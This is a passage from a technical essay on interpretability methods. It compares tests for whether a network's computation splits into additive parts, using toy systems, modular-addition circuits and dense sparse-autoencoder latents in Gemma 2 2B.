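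A more basic problem is that the method looks for short descriptions of the weights, while the researchers want short descriptions of the computation. They concede that the first is "merely a proxy measure" for the second. In one theoretical construction, layers only 21 neurons wide contain 64 separate circuits, and the weights of eight circuits at a time add up to a matrix of rank one. Measured by rank alone, those eight circuits are as simple as one. The researchers intend the penalty on frequent use to separate them, but say there may be other failures of this kind that they have not yet found. The French contract flag is a smaller example of the same gap. The sum a + b and the flag max(0, a + b − 1) have identical incoming weights, which take the same number of bits to describe, but the sum is divisible and the flag is not, solely because of the neuron's threshold.

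## Which tests give the right answer on small systems whose workings are known?

When two tests disagree about part of a language model, we have no known right answer to check them against, but for a system with only a few variables, we can work out the answer by hand. The five systems below are constructed examples, so they show what mistakes a test can make, but not how often it makes them on large models.

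### Five systems and their results

Let a and b be independent, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let a network store them on separate axes.

- The *sum* outputs y = a + b.
- The *product* outputs y = ab, which is 1 if the signs match and −1 if they differ.
- The *chain* copies a into u, copies u into v, and outputs v. Its two parts are u and v.
- The *circle* stores the ideal week as seven evenly spaced points with coordinates p and q, and outputs p + q.
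- The *angle adder* takes two independent angles, s and t, each equally likely to be any of seven evenly spaced values. It stores the cosine and sine of each angle and outputs cos(s + t).

In each case, the question is whether the output is a sum of one term per part. The removal column gives the interaction when the parts are replaced by their averages, which are all 0 here. The starting point is a = b = 1, or s = t = 0 for the angle adder. The sections below explain the last two columns.

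| System | A sum of one term per part? | Separability index | Interaction under removal | Scrubbing score | Interaction share over all settings | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | yes | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 bit |
| Product | no | 0 | −1 | 100% | 100% | 1 bit |
| Chain | yes | 0 | −1 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Circle | yes | 1.95 bits | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Angle adder | no | 0 | −1 | 100% | 100% | 1.95 bits |

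Only the interaction share over all settings agrees with the correct answer in every row.

### Tests that use only the activations

The sum and the product have identical activations, the four corners of a square, with a separability index of 0 and a mixture index of 0.5. Any test that ignores the output must therefore give both systems the same result. "Divisible" is correct for the sum but a false negative for the product and the angle adder. The circle produces a false positive because its coordinates depend on each other, even though the output only adds them.

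Measuring the description length of the activations doesn't help. If we code +1 as "on" and −1 as "off", two separate dictionary entries for a and b take 2 bits per input, while three entries, for "only a", "only b" and "both", take 3H(1/4) ≈ 2.43 bits. Under the code of Ayonrinde and colleagues, the description is therefore shorter with separate entries for both the sum and the product. In the chain, u and v are always equal, so describing them jointly takes 1 bit instead of 2. Treating a shorter joint code as a sign of indivisibility would give the wrong answer for both the chain and the circle.

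These are mistakes only if we use the tests to judge computations. As statements about storage, all of these results are correct.

### Removing one part, then both

When a = b = 1, the sum is 2. Removing either part lowers it by 1 and removing both lowers it by 2, so the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The product is 1, and removing either part or both lowers it to 0, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

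The chain also gives −1, but for a different reason. Removing u leaves v with nothing to copy, so removing either part destroys the whole output. This is a false positive, since the chain is two separate steps. The same ambiguity exists in GPT-2, where Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured interactions from −0.004 to −0.503 between heads that work in series. They note that earlier work classed such dependencies as AND structures, which is also how one would label a real conjunction.

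Averaging the interaction over inputs can produce a false negative. The product's interaction is −ab, which is −1 when the signs match and +1 when they differ, so its average over the four inputs is 0. The angle adder's interaction, −cos(s + t), also averages to 0. We can avoid this by recording the interaction on each input, or by scoring how strongly the output favours the right answer. If the score is y multiplied by the correct sign, the product's interaction is −1 on every input.

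The alternative definition of reducibility in Engels and colleagues' appendix also classifies the sum and the product correctly. Running each part alone and adding the outputs gives 1 + 1 = 2 for the sum, which matches the full output, but 0 + 0 = 0 for the product, whose full output is 1. However, a constant can cause an error if the test is applied to exact outputs. For y = a + b + 1, adding the separate runs counts the 1 twice, so the test fails even though the output is still a sum. Measuring changes from a baseline, as the interaction formula does, removes this problem.

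### Setting every part to every value

A *full-factorial design* tests every combination of the parts' possible values. The experimenter fixes the value of every part in each run, so no part can respond to a change in another.

| First part | Second part | Product | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |

The interaction is the sum of the outputs for the two rows where the settings match, minus the outputs for the other two. It is 4 for the product and 0 for the chain. In the chain, u affects the output only through v, so it has no effect while v is fixed. The removal test failed because it let v change when u was missing. One extra run, which sets u and leaves v free to change, shows that v copies u, so the parts are in series.

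With more than two values per part, we can divide the whole table of outputs into

y(a, b) = m + r(a) + c(b) + i(a, b)

Here m is the overall average, r(a) is m subtracted from the average output for that value of a, and c(b) is the same for b. The remainder, i(a, b), is the interaction. If i is zero everywhere, the output is a sum of one term per part. The interaction share is the average of i² divided by the variance of y. It is 100% for the product because the average output is 0 for each value of a and each value of b, so r and c are zero everywhere.

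The French contract flag falls between these extremes. If the two facts are independent and each holds for half of all texts, then m is 1/4 and r, c and i are each 1/4 or −1/4, so the interaction accounts for a third of the variance. If each fact holds for only 1% of texts, the share rises to 98%, although the computation is the same. As long as every combination sometimes occurs, how common each setting is affects the size of the share but not whether it is exactly zero.

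The interaction share from a full-factorial design can't always distinguish a harmless arrangement from a conjunction. Suppose a main part and a backup can each produce the output alone. The output is then 0 when both are off and 1 in the other three cases, so it isn't a sum of separate contributions from the two parts. If the four settings are equally common, the interaction share is again a third. We have to look at the table of outputs to see that either part is enough here, whereas the French flag needs both.

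Some settings may also be unnatural. If the circle's axes are turned so that all seven points have different values of p and of q, 42 of the 49 possible combinations never occur in normal operation. This is harmless when the network only adds p and q, but in a trained network such a combination could trigger behaviour that ordinary text never does.

### A second use for scrubbing scores

For the sum and the product, a natural causal scrubbing hypothesis is that one axis carries a and the other carries b. Because each variable has only two possible values, any replacement that agrees on the variable is identical to the original, so both systems score 100%. The corresponding hypotheses for the other three systems also score 100%. As with the French flag, a pass doesn't show that the parts' effects add, and taking it to show that would give a false negative for the product and the angle adder.

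Weaker hypotheses are more informative. Suppose the hypothesis is that only a matters. To test it, we take b from a random input and measure the squared error against the original output. For the sum, the average error is 2, compared with 4 when we shuffle the labels, so a alone recovers 50% of the loss. By symmetry, so does b. For the product, resampling b gives an average error of 2, which is no better than shuffling the labels, so each variable alone recovers 0%, although together they recover everything.

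This is the full-factorial calculation in another form. If the parts are independent and the score uses squared error, the loss recovered by one part alone equals the share of variance from that part's own term. The interaction share is 100% minus the sum of the separate scores. For the French flag in the earlier scrubbing example, the hypothesis that only "in French" matters recovered 33%, and the matching hypothesis about contracts would recover another 33%, leaving a third for the interaction. That example used a different loss, but its network was always equally confident, so its loss also rose in proportion to the number of errors.

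### Is synergy the same as indivisibility?

Information theory has its own way to describe a whole that is more than its parts. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced *partial information decomposition*, which divides the information that a and b provide about y into four amounts:

I(a, b; y) = R + U_a + U_b + S

R is *redundancy*, the information that a and b both provide. U_a is the information that only a provides, and U_b is the information that only b provides. S is *synergy*, the information available only from the two together. The information from a alone is I(a; y) = R + U_a, and likewise for b. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so the method also needs a definition of redundancy. Williams and Beer define it by taking the smaller of the amounts of information that a and b provide about each value of y, and averaging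 over the values.

The product has 1 bit of synergy. Neither a nor b alone gives any information about whether the signs match, but together they determine the answer. Redundancy can't exceed the information a provides alone, which is 0, so the result doesn't depend on how we define redundancy.

The sum also has synergy. Its output is 2, 0 or −2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so a and b together provide 1.5 bits. Once we know a, two equally likely outputs remain, so a alone provides 0.5 bits, as does b. Subtracting the equations for the single parts from the first equation gives

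S − R = 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5

Redundancy is never negative, so any definition that satisfies these equations gives the sum at least half a bit of synergy. With Williams and Beer's definition, R is 0.5 bits and S is 1 bit, the same synergy as for the product. This is a false positive, because synergy measures how much the second part reduces the uncertainty that remains once we know the first, not whether their contributions add. For example, if a is 1, we still need b to know whether the output is 0 or 2.

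Changing one coefficient can matter more than replacing a sum with a product. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) calculates synergy by subtracting a separately defined "union" of what the parts provide. Applying both methods gives:

| Output | Synergy, Williams and Beer | Synergy, union method |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| a + 2b | 1 bit | 0 |
| ab | 1 bit | 1 bit |

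The output a + 2b has a different value for each of the four inputs, so it is equivalent to reporting a and b separately, and the union method finds no synergy. Williams and Beer's measure gives 1 bit of synergy because a and b provide equal amounts of information about every output, and the measure counts equal amounts as the same information. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) criticises the measure for this reason, using an example in which two sources provide information about different states but count as fully redundant. Neither method separates a + b from ab.

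Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. When they apply this criterion to teams of people and AI systems, they treat any positive synergy as enough, which would make adding two coin flips emergent. They also discuss measurements of synergy between pairs of attention heads, where redundancy is defined as the smaller of the two amounts of information that the heads provide individually. That definition also gives the sum of two coin flips 1 bit of synergy, so high synergy between heads doesn't show that they compute anything like a product.

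Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that some proposed requirements for redundancy are incompatible, and that the theory does not determine what counts as a part. The choice of parts changes the result in one example from *Irreducibility is Minimum Synergy Among Parts* (Griffith and Harel, 2013), where the output indicates whether two inputs differ and gives the value of a third. One of the output's two bits is irreducible if every input must be a separate part, but neither is if the first two inputs may form a single part.

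### Why parity has a short formula

Their example of complete irreducibility is *parity*, which extends the product to more inputs. With values of +1 and −1, it is

y = x₁x₂x₃…xₙ

and changing any one input reverses the answer. Someone who knows all the inputs except one therefore knows nothing about the output. The best additive approximation is the constant 0, which explains none of the variance.

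We can also compare functions by the size of the tables needed to store them. An additive function of n variables with k values each needs one list per variable, or nk entries. An arbitrary function needs an entry for every combination of values, or kⁿ entries. For two variables with two values each, both numbers are 4, so we can't use table size to tell the sum from the product above. For 20 variables with two values each, an additive function needs 40 entries and an arbitrary one needs 1,048,576.

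Parity is not additive, but a network can compute it without the large table by multiplying the inputs one at a time. This takes 19 steps, each with a table of four entries. That makes 76 entries in total, or only 4 if every step uses the same table. The method works because the network only has to store the product so far. After ten inputs, that product is either 1 or −1, whereas computing an arbitrary function might require distinguishing all 1,024 combinations of those ten inputs.

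So a computation can be completely irreducible to a sum and still have a short description as a series of steps. Even the product of two inputs splits if the network may apply a curve to their sum, because for values of +1 and −1

ab = (a + b)²/2 − 1

### Adding angles takes multiplication

The angle adder looks as indivisible as the product. If we know s but not t, the total s + t is still equally likely to be any of the seven angles, so s alone provides no information about the output. The two angles together determine it, which gives 1.95 bits of synergy, and the interaction share is 100%. But trigonometry provides a way to split the calculation:

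cos(s + t) = cos s cos t − sin s sin t

The network can compute two products and subtract one from the other. Because the subtraction is additive, the damage from removing each product separately adds up to the damage from removing both together. The tests indicate an interaction between the angles s and t because the computation splits into the two products rather than into one part for each angle.

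Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this algorithm in a trained network. They trained a transformer with one layer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training, and the network learned to answer almost all the others correctly. For input numbers a and b, it works as follows:

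1. It converts each number into angles wa and wb, represented by their sines and cosines. Each frequency w is a whole multiple of 2π/113, so adding 113 to a number leaves its sines and cosines unchanged.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these values to obtain cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights combine them into cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct remainder.
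4. The network adds the results for several frequencies.

With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998 times as much as the right answer. The right answer scores highest at every frequency, but the wrong answers that come close differ between frequencies, so adding the scores across frequencies widens the gap.

The network mainly used five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues identified ten directions in the MLP's output, two for each frequency. Along each direction, a single multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. The coefficients of the separate products were also nearly in the proportion that the identity requires. At one frequency, they were 44.6 for the product of cosines and −43.6 for the product of sines. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved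 its performance.

Under the identity, the score for any one answer is a sum of ten terms, each a function of a multiplied by a function of b. An arbitrary function of two numbers that each take 113 values can need 113 such terms.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in an image-generating model that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. But networks can also do the task in other ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings can produce different circuits for the same addition problem.

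A simple algorithm can look complicated when it is split into the wrong parts, as happened with networks trained to multiply with remainders. When researchers looked for the frequencies that suit addition, these networks seemed to use nearly all of them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the networks use only a few if we first replace each number with its *discrete logarithm*, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to produce it. For example, if the base is 3 and we take remainders after division by 7, then 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Their product is 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, as does 2 × 6 = 12. Multiplying therefore only requires adding exponents, which the network can do by adding angles.

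### In what order should researchers use the tests?

The activation tests are a reasonable place to start because they need no interventions and can suggest which subspaces to examine. They shouldn't be used to decide whether something is a computation, since they gave both false positives and false negatives. Causal scrubbing can then check what information each candidate part carries.

The next step is to remove the parts separately and together, and to record the interaction on each input, not just the average. If the interaction stays near zero across several inputs and replacement values, the parts' effects probably add. If it doesn't, researchers should set the parts to every combination of values while holding later parts fixed. This takes kⁿ runs for n parts with k values each, but it prevents earlier parts from acting through later ones.

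An interaction that remains could still come from a backup or from the choice of output scale, as in the gain example earlier, so the next step is to check for both. The product's interaction would remain after a change of scale, because raising a raises the output when b is 1 and lowers it when b is −1. The last step is to look for intermediate quantities, such as the two products in the angle adder. Measuring synergy can't replace any of these steps, because a plain sum and a product have the same synergy score.

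## Are always-active latents irreducible, or only common?

Under the definition of Engels and colleagues, a one-dimensional feature is irreducible, however simple it is, because it has no second coordinate to split off. Distance from the start of the sentence and a single yes-or-no fact are both irreducible in this sense. How often a feature is active doesn't affect whether it is irreducible, because the definition ignores inputs on which the feature is inactive.

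Calling a dense latent irreducible can therefore be true but uninformative. A more useful question is whether the value along its line is one variable or the sum of several. Suppose 50 independent features, each present on 1% of tokens, all push the activation slightly along the same line. At least one of them is present on 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40% of tokens, so a latent that points along that line is dense even though it doesn't track any single variable. A latent for position is dense because every token has a position. Both latents are dense and one-dimensional, so measuring frequency and dimension can't distinguish them.

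### Removing the dense subspace and training again

Sun and colleagues first asked whether dense latents come from the language model or from SAE training. They trained an SAE on layer 25, the last layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, and found the subspace spanned by latents active on more than 10% of tokens. They set the part of each activation in that subspace to zero and trained a new SAE on the rest. For comparison, they did the same with the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the experiment with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

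An SAE trained on activations with the dense subspace removed learned far fewer dense latents than the original or the comparison SAE. So something in that subspace causes dense latents, because if SAEs produced them regardless of the data, the new SAE should have built more of them from the remaining activations. Longer training doesn't remove dense latents, since their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

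The experiment doesn't show what that something is. Deleting the line would get rid of the dense latent even if 50 unrelated features shared that line. The comparison is also imperfect because it matches the number of latents removed, and dense latents probably account for much more of the variance. The effect of removing an equal amount of variance elsewhere is unknown.

An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that SAEs with different random starting weights recover the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. Sun and colleagues suggest this happens because dense latents are active together so often that sparsity does little to determine which axes the SAE learns. If a model stores position in the sentence, s, and position in the paragraph, p, along two perpendicular directions, latents for s + p and s − p reconstruct the activations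 as well as latents for s and p. Each of the mixed latents lies on one line, so it counts as irreducible even though it combines two variables. Something like this may happen in Gemma, where the directions that correlate with distance from the last full stop also correlate with distance from the last line break.

### Two latents for one line

Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent has an encoder direction e, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction d, which it adds to the reconstruction. Sun and colleagues define the *antipodality score* of latent i as

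sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

A pair of exactly opposite latents scores (−1)(−1) = 1. A pair of identical latents would also score 1, but the researchers found high scores only when both cosines were close to −1. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and the same trend appeared in GPT-2 and in a second type of SAE.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives the pairs from the training objective. It considers data along a single line and an ideal SAE whose loss penalizes reconstruction error and the total activity of its latents. The SAE adds a fixed bias to every reconstruction, so the latents only have to supply the difference. Suppose a variable takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 equally often. With a bias of 1, a single latent can supply every difference, at an average activity of 3. With a bias of 3, the median, the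 SAE needs two opposite latents, but the average activity falls to 2.2. If the values were 1, 1, 1, 4 and 10, the median would be 1 and a single latent would be best.

In the limit of a small penalty, a variable gets two latents if it is at its lowest value less than half the time, and it never needs more than two. A variable that is always present therefore appears as two latents. Each is active on at most half of the tokens, because at most half of the values lie on each side of a median. This fits the range of 10% to 50% that Sun and colleagues give for dense latents.

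The pair also wastes bits. If each latent is on for half of the tokens, a code that treats them separately uses 2H(1/2) = 2 bits per token to record which are on, while a joint code needs only 1 bit, for the sign.

One remedy is to allow negative activations. *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the latents with the largest absolute values, so a single latent can cover both ends of a line. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that this change cut reconstruction error by 30–40% on some artificial data but, contrary to earlier reports, increased it on both real models tested. The two ends of a line also need not have opposite meanings. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found strongly two-sided latents mostly in attention layers, where they made up 12 of the 64 most active latents in one model, and it warns against reading its examples as evidence of opposed concepts.

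A variable can also be always present without producing any dense latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs on a circle and found that covering it with more latents, each active on a shorter arc, slightly lowers the loss. If a circular feature were present on every token and 24 latents each covered a separate, equal arc, each latent would be active on about 4% of tokens, so a search for latents active on more than 10% of tokens would miss them all.

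### Simple quantities that are always relevant

Sun and colleagues then used an automatic test for each class to sort the dense latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| Class | A dense latent belongs if |
|---|---|
| Position | its direction has a rank correlation beyond ±0.4 with the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text |
| Initial letter | at least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character |
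| Meaningful word | the part of speech predicts its activity with a score above 0.75 |
| Entropy control ("nullspace") | more than 20% of its encoder weight lies in directions that the output nearly ignores |
| Context-dependent topic | more than 75% of the changes caused by steering go the intended way |
| First principal component | its cosine similarity with that component is above 0.75 |

The position latents come closest to simple variables that the model always needs. The researchers measured the activations of 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens along each dense latent's decoder direction. Directions for position in the sentence and paragraph were common before layer 10, while directions for position in the whole text occurred at all depths. Adding line breaks only for formatting did not disturb the paragraph latent they examined, so it seems to track real paragraphs. However, a direction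 needed a rank correlation with position of only 0.4 to count. That accounts for 16% of the variation in rank, so a direction that just passes may mostly carry something else. The researchers also didn't test whether changing the stored position changed the model's predictions to match.

The initial-letter latents relate to the next token. One of them is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. In layer 25, 114 latents passed the letter test, but only 21 were dense. Some of the others are narrower, such as one for words starting with "br", which is active on 0.6% of tokens. Latents with similar content therefore fall on both sides of the 10% line, which suggests that the line separates latents only by how often they are active.

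No layers follow layer 25, so if we hold the final normalisation fixed, these latents' contributions to the logits add up, or very nearly. For this class, the architecture itself is evidence of divisibility. But the researchers identified the latents from their weights, without removing any of them.

The evidence for part of speech is weaker. The score averages the share of tokens with the latent on that belong to the category and the share of tokens with it off that don't. Guessing gives 0.5. On about 200,000 tokens of tagged text, categories such as verbs predicted the dense latents poorly. Combining nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into "meaningful words" raised the score to about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers. A latent with that score could still fail to match the category on a fifth of tokens.

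A part of speech may not correspond to any single latent. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) assigned a group of latents to each part of speech and found that most tokens in a category activate some of the latents in its group. The latents for nouns also responded slightly to a neighbouring adjective. So a dense latent that roughly tracks whether a token is a meaningful word may represent only part of a variable that the SAE has spread over many latents.

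### A direction that rescales every prediction

The entropy latents behave differently. The *unembedding matrix*, which turns the final activation into logits, barely responds to some directions. Sun and colleagues took the ten directions it responds to least. In layer 25, 99.6% of latents had less than a fifth of their encoder weight in those directions. Of the remaining 0.4%, 75% were dense, and these made up 40% of the layer's dense latents.

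A direction that the unembedding matrix maps to zero can still affect the output through normalisation. Suppose the final activation has a part of length 4 in such a direction and a perpendicular part of length 3, so normalisation divides it by 5. Deleting the first part lowers the divisor to 3, which multiplies every difference between logits by 5/3. If the logits of two candidate tokens differed by 2.4, they now differ by 4, and the probability of the likelier token rises from 92% to 98%. The entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, falls from 0.41 to 0.13 bits.

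The experiments fit this account. Removing the direction of one pair of latents lowered the entropy of the model's predictions. This effect was much smaller when the researchers froze the normalisation scale. The pair's activity also correlated strongly with entropy. Other latents in the class had almost no effect, so the geometric test also selects some latents that do something else. Sun and colleagues suggest that these might carry signals related to *attention sinks*, tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever they mean.

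So the model stores one number along this direction and multiplies everything else by it, like the gain d in the earlier example y = d(a + b). Because the scale's effect isn't additive, a joint-removal test on the logits should find that it interacts with almost every other contribution. The computation still splits into a scale and the logits it multiplies. Bushnaq and colleagues presume that their nearly always-active weight subcomponents interact with most of the others, and a shared scale is one way that could happen.

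### Directions whose meaning depends on the text

In the middle layers, some dense latents stay active for long stretches of text. When the main topic changes, the active latent often turns off and its opposite turns on. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues suspect that such a direction acts as a register, marking which of the current ideas is active, and has no fixed meaning of its own.

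They tested this by steering the model:

1. They gave Gemma a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent of a pair had been active for at least five tokens in a row.
2. They let the model continue the text without interference.
3. They removed the pair's line from the activation, pushed the activation towards one latent or the other at twice its earlier strength, and generated new continuations.
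4. Another language model judged whether each continuation was more like the first latent's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear.

A *flip* is a change of judgement from one latent to the other. If steering had no directed effect, about half of the flips should go the intended way. For one pair of latents in layer 13, 81.5% of flips went the intended way.

The researchers then replaced the example phrases with phrases from other texts. Across the 11 pairs they report, the judge called 2.4% to 5.1% of cases unclear with phrases from the same text, and 53% to 80% with phrases from other texts. We'd expect this if the direction's meaning depends on the context. But part of the gap would appear anyway, because a continuation of a text about a casino resembles other phrases from that text. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might also have a general meaning too abstract for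 the judge to recognise. The flips are better evidence that the direction has a causal role, because they depend on which way the researchers pushed.

If the register idea is right, the number on the line is simple, but its effect depends on what else the model has stored about the text. The two would then combine more like a product than a sum. To test this, researchers could set the register to several values, vary the stored topics independently, and measure the interaction. The steering experiment varied only the register within each text.

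### The main direction of variance

Another pair of latents lines up with the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. Sun and colleagues could not easily interpret this pair. They found that the other dense latents had little weight even in the top five components, which suggests that most dense latents do not simply cover the few directions with the most variance.

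*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* traces the first component to *massive activations*, extremely large values in a few coordinates that often occur at particular tokens. In the middle layers of ten models, this direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. It need not be always active, because a direction can dominate the variance either by varying throughout the text or by being extremely large at one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, excluding the first token of each text reduced its share from 97% to 3%, so nearly all of that variance came from one position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same exclusion left its share at 99.7%.

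Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half of the dense latents. The letter and entropy tests cover up to 60% of those in layer 25, so most of the unexplained ones must be in other layers. They think some of the unexplained latents are noisy sums of sparse features, like the 50 unrelated features above, but they have no test to distinguish these from truly dense variables.

### Which tests have researchers run on each class?

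| Class | What the evidence supports | Evidence so far | Joint removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | simple variable | correlation | no |
| Initial letter | simple variable | weights | no |
| Meaningful word | simple variable, only loosely matched | prediction from tagged text | no |
| Entropy control | scales other computations, for at least one pair | removal with normalisation free and frozen | partly |
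| Context-dependent topic | unexplained | steering | no |
| First principal component | unexplained role | alignment, removal in pieces | yes, mostly in other models |
| The remaining dense latents | unexplained | retraining only | no |

Sun and colleagues did not compute the separability or mixture index, run causal scrubbing, or compare description lengths for any class. The indices would be trivial for a single line, but not for several dense directions together. For instance, the position directions could form a curve whose coordinates depend on one another.

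Freezing the normalisation is only part of a joint-removal test. It identifies the path by which the entropy pair acts, but it doesn't measure how the pair interacts with any other particular feature. The removals described earlier from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* are a full joint-removal test for the first principal component, and the separate effects did not add up. In four models, removing only the part of a latent's contribution perpendicular to the component caused 88–100% of the average damage from removing the whole contribution. This is probably because several latents jointly reconstruct the component and their perpendicular parts cancel, so removing one latent disrupts the cancellation. That interaction comes from how the SAE represents the activation and is not evidence of an indivisible computation in the model.

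### How much depends on training choices?

Training choices can produce dense latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) varied k, the number of latents an SAE may use on each token, for GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 coordinates. Solutions with many dense latents appeared from about k = 256, and especially at k = 512. With that many latents available, an SAE can do well by learning the directions with the most variance and using them all the time. These dense latents also seemed less interpretable. But this result applies to very large values of k, and Sun and colleagues found that changing k or the dictionary size in one layer of Gemma neither removed the latents for the first principal component nor added many more.

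At ordinary budgets, the usual sparsity penalty still does little to discourage dense latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that it depends only on the latents' average frequency, so one latent active on 10% of tokens is penalized as much as ten that are each active on 1%. They added a term quadratic in the frequency, which made the penalty for a latent with frequency p proportional to p + p²/p₀. With p₀ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.20 for the single latent and 0.11 in total for the ten rare ones.

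In SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, the penalty largely eliminated the dense latents and slightly increased reconstruction error. Interpretability, with each latent's score weighted by its frequency, stayed the same or improved slightly. But an SAE can also satisfy the penalty by splitting one dense latent into ten rare ones, and Smith and colleagues say that this may be all that happened. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of their post that describes the method, objected that the dense latents might be axes of a subspace that the model does use densely. In that case, splitting them would improve the SAE's scores but make it a worse description of the model.

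Training can also change which latents represent a direction without changing the direction. In GPT-2, different training runs rebuilt the first principal component from different latents, and only 6.4% of the 50 most important latents in one run had a match in another. Adding a penalty on the size of the activations raised the share with a match to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction by less than 1%. In Gemma 2 2B, two latents closely aligned with the component appeared in every run even without the penalty. This fits the opposed pair that Sun and colleagues found.

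In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues handled the dense part of the activation separately by training a linear map alongside the SAE. The map can pass 24 dimensions of the activation without any sparsity. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84% and improved the SAE's scores on tests of how well its latents isolate known concepts. Removing the 24 dimensions from the model multiplied its loss by 7.5, compared with only 2.8 for removing the top 24 principal components, which point in almost the same directions.

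These figures support the view that the dense part matters to the model, but they're hard to interpret as amounts of information. Gemma has about 256,000 possible tokens, so guessing evenly among them gives a loss of about 12.5. If the intact model's loss was above 1.7, as is likely for ordinary text, the damaged model did worse than even guessing. In that case, removing the dense part must have pushed the model towards confident errors as well as deleting information. Deng and colleagues removed the dimensions together, so their result doesn't show whether the dimensions interact.

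They describe this component as inherently unsuitable for sparse representation, which is different from being irreducible. For example, a representation could consist of 24 independent quantities, each stored along its own perpendicular direction and changing on every token. It would split perfectly into 24 parts, with a separability index of zero, but all 24 would always be active, so no code that uses only a few of them per token could reproduce it. If the quantities were also Gaussian with equal variances, every rotation of the axes would give 24 independent quantities, and an SAE would have no way to find the original ones. That would produce what the workshop paper reports, a stable subspace whose individual latents change from run to run.

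Latents can be made harder to split without becoming rarer. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trained SAEs with a penalty on latents whose directions a second SAE could rebuild from simpler parts. The resulting latents were active together less often, and language models could explain them better. The penalised and ordinary SAEs both used an average of 64 latents per token, and the spread of activation frequencies across latents was similar. The penalty increased reconstruction error by 9.3%.
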